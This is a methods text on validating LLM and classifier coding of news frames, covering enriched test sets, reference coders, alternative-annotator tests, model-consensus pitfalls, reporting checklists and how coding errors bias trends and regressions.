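For a category as rare as catastrophic risk, a random test set contains too few cases to estimate recall. The researcher can instead use the machine's codes to choose which articles people read. Suppose a machine codes 10,000 articles for catastrophic risk and flags 400. Coders read 200 of the flagged articles and 300 of the others, in random order and without knowing which are which.

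| Machine's code | Articles in the corpus | Articles read | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 400 | 200 | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Absent | 9,600 | 300 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

Precision is 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60, and needs no weighting because it concerns only the flagged articles. Recall is 240 ÷ (240 + 32), or 0.88, because each flagged article the coders read represents 2 articles and each unflagged one represents 32. Without weighting, the estimate would be 120 ÷ 121, or 0.99, which is too high.

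Even that estimate is weak because it depends on a single missed article. Finding one in a sample of 300 is compatible with anywhere from one to about 177 missed articles in the corpus, which puts recall between 0.58 and almost 1. The researcher can improve the estimate by reading most of the unflagged articles that contain words such as "extinction" or that a second model flags. If that leaves 9,200 articles and the coders find no cases in a sample of 300 of them, there could still be about 90 cases, so the report should give recall as a range.

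An enriched test set makes precision look too high unless the results are weighted, for the same reason that it raises the share of human coders' "yes" codes that are correct. The machine in the 500-article example finds 80 percent of the risk articles and wrongly flags 4.4 percent of the others. Its precision would be 0.95 in a test set where half the articles contained the frame, but 0.15 in a corpus where 1 percent did. *MUSES* (2026), which trained a classifier to find citations that shape a new paper, reports a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.93 on 1,202 passages. The underlying sample deliberately included extra citations of this kind, so precision among ordinary citations is probably lower.

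### Whose codes should be the reference?

The simplest reference for judging machine coding is one expert's codes. Kunjar and colleagues had two people code 100 articles for mpox frames, and after two rounds their kappa was 0.84. The first author's codes then served as the reference. The first author had also coded the 400 articles used to train and adjust the classifiers, so the classifiers could score higher by learning that person's habits. An LLM working only from the written codebook would not have this advantage. One expert is a reasonable choice when a category takes technical knowledge, such as whether an article describes an AI system correctly, but different people should then code the training and test articles if possible.

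A consensus of several coders depends less on any one person, but it still contains errors. Suppose 50 of 500 articles contain a risk frame, and the consensus misses 10 percent of them and wrongly includes 1 percent of the others. Measured against that consensus, a machine that coded every article correctly would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.91, because its correct codes would count as mistakes wherever the consensus was wrong.

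Xu and colleagues propose estimating this ceiling by having a second pair of people, who took no part in creating the reference, code the same texts. If they also often differ from the reference, some of the machine's apparent errors come from the difficulty of the task. Raising a model's score above what independent people achieve may only fit it to the quirks of the reference coders. This check is useful, but Xu and colleagues use an arbitrary formula to divide the errors. The share of the machine's errors they attribute to the task is the human error rate divided by the sum of the human and machine rates. If people and the machine each differ from the reference on 20 percent of texts, the formula attributes half of the machine's errors to the machine, although it did no worse than the people. The two error rates side by side are easier to interpret.

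Researchers can also keep each coder's codes separate, which makes sense when a text supports more than one reading. They then compare the machine's agreement with each coder to the coders' agreement with each other. Suppose two coders reach an alpha of 0.75. A machine that reaches 0.74 with each of them agrees with them about as well as a third coder would. If it reaches 0.88 with one and 0.66 with the other, it mostly reproduces one person's reading, and merging the two coders' codes into one reference would hide this.

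### Testing whether the machine could replace a coder

No single F1 score shows that machine coding is good enough, because the best achievable score depends on the task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the machine directly with human coders, which requires at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out one coder at a time and checks whether that coder or the machine agrees more with the remaining coders. Suppose coders A and B and the machine mark an article "risk", and coder C marks it "no risk". With C left out, the machine matches both remaining coders and C matches neither, so the machine wins. With A left out, the machine and A both match B but not C, and the tie counts as a win for both.

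Over 100 articles, the machine might be closer than coder A to the other coders on seven, A closer on eight, and the two tied on 85. The machine is then at least as good as A on 92 percent of articles, and A at least as good as the machine on 93 percent. The test subtracts a margin from the human figure because machine coding is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.10 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.15, the machine's 0.92 has to be significantly higher than 0.78, which it is in this example. The researcher repeats the test for each coder, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the machine if it passes against at least half of the coders.

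A model that passes the test is an acceptable substitute for the human coders, but its codes may still not be good enough for a study. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to climate news that four trained coders had coded for frames, and all four commercial models passed against every coder. But the coders' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.57, a level at which Krippendorff would discard the data. Researchers can also make the test easier to pass by recruiting weak coders, so Calderon and colleagues insist that human agreement be reported.

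The test can also pass a machine that never finds a rare category. If the coders agreed perfectly in the 500-article example, a machine that never found the frame would tie with each of them on 90 percent of articles and lose on only 10 percent, which is within the margin of 0.15. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving more weight to articles in the rarer category.

Omar, Dror and colleagues revised the procedure in *AltRA-Test* (2026). Their version doesn't require the same people to code every text. A computer repeatedly draws three human codes per text, replaces one with the machine's code and compares alpha before and after. By default, the machine passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10 percent. This version handles the rare frame better, because alpha would fall from 1 to 0.46 if a machine that never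 finds the frame replaced one of three coders who agree perfectly.

There is some evidence that the new test passes accurate models and fails inaccurate ones. Omar and colleagues tried it on images with known correct labels, which human annotators got right 94 percent of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. News frames have no known correct labels to check against. The test also can't detect errors that the machine shares with the coders, and its result still depends on which coders the machine is compared with. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. That minimum prevents meaningless results, but it is far below what content analysis requires.

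### Why agreement among models is not validation

Human coding is expensive, so some researchers have proposed using several LLMs to create the reference codes. In the protocol from *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026), 10 to 15 models code the same texts with the same prompt. The researcher calculates alpha among the models, takes the majority code for each text, and examines how closely each model matches the majority and how much the models disagree. Comparison with human codes is optional but recommended when they exist.

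de-Marcos and colleagues write that they do not assume agreement implies validity. Yet they also treat high agreement as grounds for strong confidence in the majority codes, and their own results show why that is risky. They ran eleven models on 1,000 texts from each of several public collections that already had labels.

| Task | Alpha among the eleven models | Majority codes that matched the existing labels |
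|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.90 | 87% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 95% |
| Purpose of a citation, with category definitions | 0.68 | 78% |
| Purpose of a citation, with category names only | 0.57 | 75% |

Alpha was lower for the harder task, so it is somewhat informative. But it was almost the same for news topics and film reviews, even though the majority differed from the existing labels more than twice as often on news topics. A researcher could not have known from the alpha of 0.90 alone that about one code in eight would differ from the existing labels.

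For news topics, agreement with the majority was also a poor guide to the best model. Nine of the other ten models agreed with the majority more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but Gemini matched the existing labels most often, 91 percent of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the majority most closely and matched the labels 86 percent of the time. On citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash was closest to both the majority and the labels. Without human codes, a researcher would not know whether the model closest to the majority was also the best. The existing labels may contain errors too, as de-Marcos and colleagues point out, but a person still has to read the texts to decide whether the models or the labels are wrong.

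Models can agree on a wrong code because they learned from similar text and, in this protocol, receive the same prompt. If the prompt for catastrophic risk left out the rule that excludes job losses, all eleven models might flag "AI will wipe out half of office jobs", and alpha would be high despite the error.

Choosing only texts on which models agree makes the results look better. Haman's ContentBench contains 1,000 invented posts about research, and includes a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 give it the same label. Two of these models also wrote the posts. The best low-cost models match the labels at least 97 percent of the time. Haman reviewed every label by hand, but says that the results apply to clearly classifiable posts and are not definitive evidence that models equal trained human coders.

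Measuring agreement among models is still useful before validation. Adding definitions to the citation prompt raised alpha from 0.57 to 0.68, so a researcher can use several models to find unclear instructions cheaply. People who review the texts on which the models disagree should also read some on which they agree.

### What a paper must report

Many papers leave out information that readers need to judge machine coding. Desai and colleagues found that for 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers described the concept in only a word or short phrase. For six tasks, researchers compared machine codes with human codes without reporting how well the human coders agreed with each other. Many comparisons relied on percent agreement or a correlation, which have the same faults here as when comparing human coders.

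Several checklists now exist. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) works through one called GUIDE-LLM, whose 14 core items include the exact model, its settings and how the researcher validated its output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that researchers should report the prompt variants they tested and any changes to the categories along the way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* asks for the size of the validation sample and how the researcher selected it. For a study of news coverage, the essential items are:

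| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Categories | The full codebook, the meaning of every code and any changes during the study |
| Machine | Model and version, dates of use, settings, full prompt, and any examples or training data |
| Development | Every prompt and model tried, and the reason for the final choice |
| Reference labels | Who coded, their training, whether they saw the machine's codes, alpha for each category and how they settled disagreements |
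| Test set | Its size, how the researcher drew it, any weights and how many times the machine ran on it |
| Results | The four counts for each category, with precision, recall, F1 and intervals, also by outlet, period and language |
| Missing codes | How many articles received no usable code, and what the researcher did with them |

Missing codes matter especially in a study of AI risk. An article that describes how a chatbot helped someone plan an attack may trigger a model's safety filter, so the model returns no code. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded texts for this reason and another that reran the model until it gave a number. If the refused articles are mostly about danger, dropping them makes the coverage look calmer than it was. Researchers can code those articles by hand and report the result with and without them.

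## How closely machines match human coders

Two recent studies compared LLMs with human coders and reached opposite conclusions. Kunjar and colleagues, who coded American news about mpox, concluded that people consistently outperformed the models. Nakamura and colleagues, who recoded texts from political science studies, concluded that recent LLMs and people are observationally equivalent, meaning that their levels of agreement do not distinguish them. Yet in both studies, the better models agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other before discussing the texts. Only the coders in the mpox study went on to discuss their disagreements.

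### Early results

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT code texts for relevance, stance, topics and frames. Haman recounts that it was more accurate than crowd workers, people paid to do short tasks online, and cost about one thirtieth as much per text. According to Kunjar and colleagues, it was less dependable on frames, where its accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent depending on the dataset.

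Small models still did poorly at identifying frames in 2025. Kaur and Arora tested Mistral-7B on about 32,000 articles that people had coded with a standard list of generic frames. Its precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.58, so on average the human coders had not recorded about six in ten of the frames it named.

### Seven frames in news about mpox

Kunjar and colleagues began with an easy task, deciding whether an article was really about the mpox epidemic. Two of them coded 500 articles and reached a kappa of 0.82, which rose to 0.97 after they recoded the 41 articles they had disagreed on. Every machine reached a kappa of at least 0.80 against the final labels. DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, scored 0.95, Naive Bayes 0.90 and Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM from Anthropic, 0.88. DeBERTa's lead over Claude could be due to chance, because DeBERTa's test set had only 150 articles. Naive Bayes did well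 because articles about mpox repeat the word "mpox".

Frames were much harder to code. The codebook described seven, and most required an article to contain at least two of Entman's four elements. The table gives the kappas for 100 articles. The machines' scores measure agreement with the first author's codes after the second round.

| Frame | Articles with the frame | Coders before discussion | Coders after discussion | Naive Bayes | DeBERTa | GPT-OSS-20B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
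|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10 | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 31 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
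| Human-interest stories | 9 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Broader health issues | 21 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Claude did best on frames that are plainly present or absent in an article. It found all 12 articles about racial disparities and eight of the nine human-interest stories, with one false positive for each frame. These counts are so small that one more mistake would have lowered the scores noticeably. Claude did worse on global relations and broader health issues, the frames on which the human coders had also disagreed most in their first round.

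Sexual stigma is the exception, because the coders agreed on it fairly well from the start. Claude found 36 of the 38 articles that contained the frame but also marked 26 others, so it put the frame in 62 percent of articles instead of 38 percent. The open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1-8B also marked far too many. The codebook excluded articles that only reported who was catching the disease, without moral judgment, and the models probably failed to apply that exclusion. DeBERTa did better on this frame, perhaps because it was trained on articles that the first author had coded.

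All five scores the study reports for Claude on epidemic preparedness are identical to those for Naive Bayes, which may be a copying error. Correcting it would probably change Claude's average by only a few hundredths. The study gives BERT a higher average F1 than DeBERTa, 0.58 against 0.53, but BERT's average leaves out global relations, a frame BERT never found. Counting that frame as zero lowers BERT's average to 0.50.

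Kunjar and colleagues tried to give a machine something like the coders' discussion. The first author corrected Llama's answers on 30 articles and explained the mistakes, and the team trained the model further on these exchanges. Its average kappa was then 0.43, compared with 0.46 without feedback. Having another copy of Llama review the answers of two others lowered kappa to 0.31, because the reviewer marked frames in far too many articles. Kunjar and colleagues argue that LLMs fall short on complex frames because they cannot work out a shared interpretation with people. The experiment only weakly supports this argument, because Llama 3.1-8B is small enough to run on a laptop and the team did not repeat the experiment with Claude.

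### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts at random for each. Most of the studies had not published their codebooks, so the team drafted new ones from the articles with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three team members did the human coding themselves. They were trained in political science but had not practiced with these codebooks, and they coded alone without discussing any cases. They therefore worked from the same written instructions as the 13 LLMs.

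Their agreement varied enormously, as these six tasks show.

| Category | Texts | Alpha among the three coders | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages written by participants in an experiment | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate policy | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | Conditions of World Bank loans | 0.73 | 88% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with retired diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
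| Enforcement of smoking bans | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

On the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4, agreement among the human coders averaged 0.61. Every model except Mistral-7B, the oldest of the thirteen, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the coders. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 with each other, while the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. A model can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other if it applies a vague rule more consistently than they do.

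A machine that matches human coders is therefore often as unreliable as they are. Only the first three tasks in the table reach Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and only the first reaches 0.800. The one task that used newspaper text is near the bottom. Some of the low figures come from rare categories, such as commercial issues, but the coders of emotive rhetoric agreed no more often than chance would predict.

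Agreement with human coders is also an imperfect measure of a machine's accuracy, because the coders make mistakes too. Suppose two people each miscode 11 percent of texts, independently, and the category applies to half the texts. Their alpha would be 0.61, and a machine that made no mistakes would reach 0.78 with each of them. The best models reached 0.64, which suggests they made mistakes about as often as the people did.

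The models also had trouble with the texts that divided the human coders. On the more reliable tasks, the 13 models' agreement with one coder averaged about 89 percent where the other two coders agreed and 66 percent where they disagreed. Two randomly chosen models disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided the people, 25 percent of the time compared with about 8 percent on texts that the people coded unanimously.

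Clearer rules reduced much of this disagreement. In one task, coders decided whether a document from a Cold War crisis discussed the domestic politics of an American adversary. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with fuller definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Everyone then recoded the same 100 texts. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several of the models and the human coders reached 0.54 to 0.64.

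The human coders may have improved partly because they wrote the codebook together and had already seen the texts. The models had only the written rules, so this can't explain their improvement. The experiment covers one task, and even the better alpha was below 0.667, but it shows that rewriting a codebook can matter more than choosing among recent models.

Nakamura and colleagues checked whether untrained coders and reconstructed codebooks explained the low human figures, using three further studies that had published detailed instructions. For British party manifestos, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with them. For nostalgic rhetoric in European manifestos, the original coders reached 0.56 with each other, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them. Training probably helps, but coders who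 worked from the original instructions still fell short of the usual standard on some concepts.

### Why the conclusions differ

Kunjar and colleagues base their conclusion on a human kappa of 0.84, which they measured after the two coders had discussed their disagreements and recoded only the disputed articles. Recoding only disputed articles tends to raise agreement even if the discussion has no effect. The coders made 700 decisions each, one for every frame in every article, and disagreed on 95 of them in the first round. If each had tossed a coin for every disputed decision, they would have agreed on about half of these, and average kappa would have risen from 0.57 to about 0.79. In fact, only 34 disagreements remained, so the discussion probably helped, but most of the rise could have come from recoding only the disputed cases.

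A fairer comparison uses the first round, before the coders discussed their labels. In that round, they disagreed with each other on 95 decisions, while Claude disagreed with the final labels on 90. The comparison does not obviously favor Claude, because the final labels reflect a discussion it took no part in. Nakamura and colleagues, whose coders never discussed their decisions, found much the same.

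The age of the models explains less of the difference. Nakamura and colleagues tested models as recent as April 2026, while Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, but both studies tested Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. On the mpox frames, these two models' kappas of 0.46 and 0.52 were somewhat below the coders' first-round agreement. On the more reliable political tasks, they scored within the same range as much newer models. Nakamura and colleagues also report that recent medium-sized and large models performed similarly. When people disagree about what a category means, a better model can't score much higher, because there is no agreed answer for it to match.

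Kunjar and colleagues asked coders to identify seven interpretive frames in whole articles, while most of the political tasks involved one category in a shorter text. Two readers are more likely to notice different things in a full article, so length may explain some of the models' difficulty with mpox news.

It is unclear whether the mpox coders' agreement after discussion reflects a better reading of the articles or only a shared one. A newcomer coding the articles from the written codebook would have tested this. Judging from the Cold War experiment, adding every ruling from the discussion to Claude's codebook would also have closed part of the gap, though perhaps not for a frame such as global relations, on which the coders reached only 0.71 even after discussion.

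### Crowd workers and specialists

Outperforming crowd workers, as ChatGPT did in 2023, is a low standard. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 Americans online and assigned each to one codebook and 20 texts. Half were easy texts, on which the LLMs had agreed most, and half were hard ones, on which they had agreed least. Overall, the crowd workers agreed with the three doctoral coders much less than the LLMs did. In two tasks for which the study gives percentages, crowd workers matched the doctoral coders on 66 percent of the easy texts, while the LLMs matched them on 96 percent. Since these were yes-or-no questions, some of the workers may have done little better than guessing.

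Five political scientists who specialized in the subjects of those two tasks coded the same texts. They agreed with each other on 93 percent of the texts that were easy for the LLMs and on 60 percent of those on which the LLMs disagreed. The sample was only 20 texts per task, but the drop is informative because nobody chose the texts based on the specialists' answers. Researchers can therefore use disagreement among LLMs to find texts that people should review, or to calculate a range for a result instead of a single figure.

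### Tasks with clear answers

Machines come much closer to the usual standard when a task has clear answers. Haman's ContentBench tests 59 low-cost models on invented posts about research, which the models must sort into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 99.8 percent of the reference labels and cost about $5 per 50,000 posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, matched 79.6 percent on the half of the test that covers all five categories equally. Haman concludes that findings based on GPT-3.5 may no longer hold, which is reasonable for this kind of task.

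The 59 models tested on ContentBench varied in how well they recognized sarcasm. On average they recognized 52 percent of the sarcastic posts and at least 93 percent of every other kind. In one post, the writer claimed to deeply admire a teaching method that had raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point exam, and only 11 models recognized the sarcasm. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, recognized 4 percent of the hardest sarcastic posts. ContentBench's labels come from stronger LLMs, so these scores do not measure how closely the models match human coders.

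Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, using 150 invented interview answers in which refugees describe what their camp still lacks. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each answer from nine categories, such as food, education and physical safety. They disagreed on only eight answers, for an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled those. Each model coded every answer seven times, and the study used its most common code.

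Of the 46 configurations (each a model with a particular setting), 32 reached an alpha of 0.80 or more with the final human codes. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922. The setting often mattered more than the brand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 when it answered at once and 0.838 when it reasoned first, which moved it from unusable to reliable on Krippendorff's scale. Stronger models gained less from reasoning, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising only from 0.815 to 0.853. A researcher who turns reasoning off to save money should therefore test how much accuracy drops.

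High overall scores hid specific weaknesses. Of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, none reliably chose "other" for a need that was not on the list. Several coded discrimination as a need for the service that had been refused, so someone turned away from a clinic because of their ethnic group was coded as needing medical treatment. Some treated any mention of children as a need for education. For a study of AI news, the difficulty with "other" is the most worrying, because models would tend to code an unfamiliar frame as the nearest familiar one.

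The test was easier than news coding in at least one respect, because the researchers had each answer written around a chosen main need, which gave most of the texts an intended code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was also one of the models tested, although it did not finish first. KoboToolbox, the organization behind the study, offers AI-assisted coding in its own software and so had an interest in the result. Still, the high human alpha is the most useful result here, because it shows that people could apply the categories consistently, and many of the models could too.

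### Recent tests on news

In newer studies of news, results also depend on the category and on how the researchers built the test. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting*, Adam, Maier and Kogler (2026) coded sentences from 440 Austrian articles about climate change as presenting threats, solutions, both or neither. BERT, trained on thousands of coded sentences, reached an F1 of 0.83. The LLM Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.78 with a detailed German prompt and the whole article as context.

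That test probably favored BERT. The researchers gave every sentence in a coded passage the same code, then randomly divided the sentences between the training and test sets. Sentences from one passage could therefore end up in both, so BERT could learn something about the articles it was later tested on. Half the test sentences also presented a threat, compared with only 23 percent of the full set. At the same error rates, BERT's precision on threats would fall from 0.80 to about 0.55 in the full set. Llama missed more threats but raised fewer false alarms, so its precision would probably fall less.

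LLMs applied codes too often in a study of French headlines, as they had for sexual stigma in the mpox news. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) used LLM labels for devices such as rhetorical questions. Kappa between these labels and the human majority ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 for the four main devices. Recall was at least 0.65 for each, but precision was as low as 0.37. Two people reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a headline used any of the attention-getting devices, but the LLM labels reached only 0.42 with people on the headlines most likely to have been in the model's training data.

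A machine's measured agreement with human coders can depend on who settles the humans' disagreements. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) coded news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Two people coded the stance of 153 items, such as whether an item blamed someone or reassured readers, and reached a kappa of only 0.48. A third analyst then decided the 67 items on which they differed. The LLM scored 0.89 against the resulting labels.

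The model agreed with the final labels far more closely than the coders had agreed with each other. It may have applied the written rules as consistently as the third analyst did. But that analyst alone decided 44 percent of the labels, so the 0.89 mostly shows that the model and this analyst interpreted the rules similarly. Having a second analyst settle the same 67 cases independently would show whether the rules lead different people to the same answer.

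Trained coders can still be well ahead of machines. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) compared two trained coders, who had coded 51 news videos, with six models that process video. The coders' alphas ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 on seven categories. The best machine setup for each category scored between 0.52 and 0.87, and beat the coders only on whether the video asks viewers to do something outside the platform. For negative news, the category closest to tone, the coders reached 0.91 and the best setup 0.60.

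The machine figures also overstate the models' performance, because they report the best of many setups for each category. The models were small, open ones, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, so larger models might have done better. When the researchers ran each model again on 50 videos, at least 97 percent of its codes stayed the same, so randomness was not the problem.

The mpox study is still the most detailed comparison of how people and machines code frames in full news articles, but stronger models have appeared since. Judging from the gains on the humanitarian answers, these models would probably handle frames with explicit rules better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. The political science tasks suggest that they would improve much less on frames whose boundaries people dispute.

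### Codebooks drafted by machines

An LLM can also create the categories. Kunjar and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B read 100 mpox articles one at a time and propose up to three codes for each. It produced 213 codes, which it merged into 21 themes and then into 11 frames, each with a definition, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Five of the seven frames that people had found had a counterpart on this list, but human-interest stories and broader health issues did not.

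Llama's list of frames was weaker than it looked. "Neurological Complications" was more a medical topic than a frame, and Llama illustrated both it and "Global Health Cooperation" with the same sentence, about the small share of patients who became very unwell. Kunjar and colleagues then had Llama code the same test articles with its own codebook and with the human one. For the five matching frames, the two sets of codes had an average kappa of 0.39, ranging from 0.18 for epidemic preparedness to 0.52 for public health failure, so frames with similar names measured different things.

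Two human teams would also write different codebooks, so this does not prove that the machine's codebook was worse. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared agreement between people with agreement between GPT-5 and people on survey answers. It used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two coders group the same items and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. People scored 0.68 with each other. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with people on detailed codes and 0.54 on the broader themes it built from them.

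GPT-5 was close to human consistency in sorting individual answers but further from it in deciding what the answers had in common, which is the harder part of defining a frame. Earlier models were much weaker at this. Marston and colleagues cite research on medical education in which 42 percent of the codes GPT-4 proposed were not reasonable.

A machine's draft can still help researchers find what people have overlooked. For example, Llama proposed "Vaccine Hesitancy" as a frame, and the human codebook had no frame of that name. A researcher could read the articles behind such a suggestion, decide whether it deserves a category and, if so, define it and test it with human coders as usual.

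## How coding errors change a study's findings

A machine coder that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other still miscodes many articles. These errors matter most when the researcher uses the codes to compute a comparison, trend or regression. They can shrink a real difference, reverse it or create a false one, even when accuracy is high.

### When the errors stay the same

Suppose a machine finds 80 percent of the articles that contain a risk frame, which is its recall. It also correctly rejects 90 percent of the articles without the frame, which is its specificity. The share of articles it marks as risk articles is the sum of its correct finds and its false alarms:

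measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If the true share rises from 10 to 30 percent, the machine reports:

earlier year: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

later year: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

The machine codes 89 percent of articles correctly in the earlier year and 87 percent in the later one. Yet the share of articles with the frame appears to rise by 14 points when it actually rose by 20, and to less than double when it actually tripled. Most of the errors are false alarms, which add 9 points to the earlier share and 7 to the later one because the earlier year has more articles without the frame.

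The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 here. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one who tosses a coin. If J is positive and both error rates are the same in both years, coding errors can shrink a trend but cannot reverse it or create one. Many researchers therefore assume that errors only make them underestimate trends.

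TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that random coding errors can only make real differences look smaller. This holds for the simplest comparisons, but random errors can create a false finding when the machine codes a control variable. Suppose tabloids and broadsheets both put 40 percent of their articles about military AI on the front page and 10 percent of their other AI articles. Military AI makes up 80 percent of the tabloids' AI coverage and 20 percent of the broadsheets'. A researcher who compares only the military articles should find no difference between the two kinds of newspaper. But if a classifier mislabels some articles at random, a larger share of the broadsheet articles it labels military will be about other AI topics, so tabloids will seem to put military AI on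 the front page more often.

Suppose a classifier identifies the military articles with a recall and a specificity of 0.80 for both kinds of newspaper. Of the articles it marks as military, 94 percent are correctly marked in the tabloids but only 50 percent in the broadsheets. Tabloids then appear to put 38 percent of their military articles on the front page, and broadsheets only 25 percent. This difference is false, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both kinds of newspaper.

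### When the errors differ between groups

In a hypothetical study of two outlets, 20 percent of each outlet's articles contain the risk frame. The classifier's recall is 0.80 for both outlets, but its specificity is 0.90 for one and 0.80 for the other, perhaps because the second is a tabloid that describes harmless products in dramatic language.

first outlet: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24

second outlet: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32

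With 5,000 articles from each outlet, the 95 percent confidence interval for this gap runs from about 6 to 10 points, although the true gap is zero. More articles would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared LLM codes for toxicity with the majority vote of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments on news articles, and found that the LLM's errors varied with the use of second-person words. Among the comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 12 percent of those without the word "you" as toxic, and 51 percent of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd worker marked 6 percent and 10 percent of the same two groups as toxic.

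Replies deep in a discussion contain "you" more often, because the writers are addressing each other. Haiku's codes therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's codes showed it falling by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

High agreement would not have ruled out the problem. Yue and Vance prove that a machine with a kappa of 0.9 against the crowd's labels could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. An LLM that coded "risk" too often when an article quoted a critic could mislead a study of AI news in the same way. If newspapers began quoting more critics, the codes would show more risk coverage even if those critics weren't discussing risk.

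*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of 10,000 patient records, in which a coder decides whether each record mentions a side effect of a drug. The true effect of taking the drug was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
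| Misses more side effects among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder's result was closest to the truth, while the two accurate coders' results were wrong in opposite directions. Accuracy would be almost no help in choosing between those two.

Real studies showed a similar pattern. Yang and Wang had eight LLMs rescore children's essays from an American trial of a reading program. All eight found that the program helped, but their estimates of its effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one. Yang and Wang also used LLMs to recode reports from Russia's largest state television network. The original study, which used crowd workers, had found that the network tended to credit Russian officials with good economic news. Codes from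 some LLMs reproduced this finding, while codes from others suggested that the network tended to blame officials for bad news.

### Reversing the arithmetic

If the researcher knows the machine's recall and specificity, the formula for the measured share can be solved for the true one:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For the later year in the first example, this gives (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.30. For the tabloid, using its own specificity, it gives (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60 = 0.20. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLMs that grade other models' answers.

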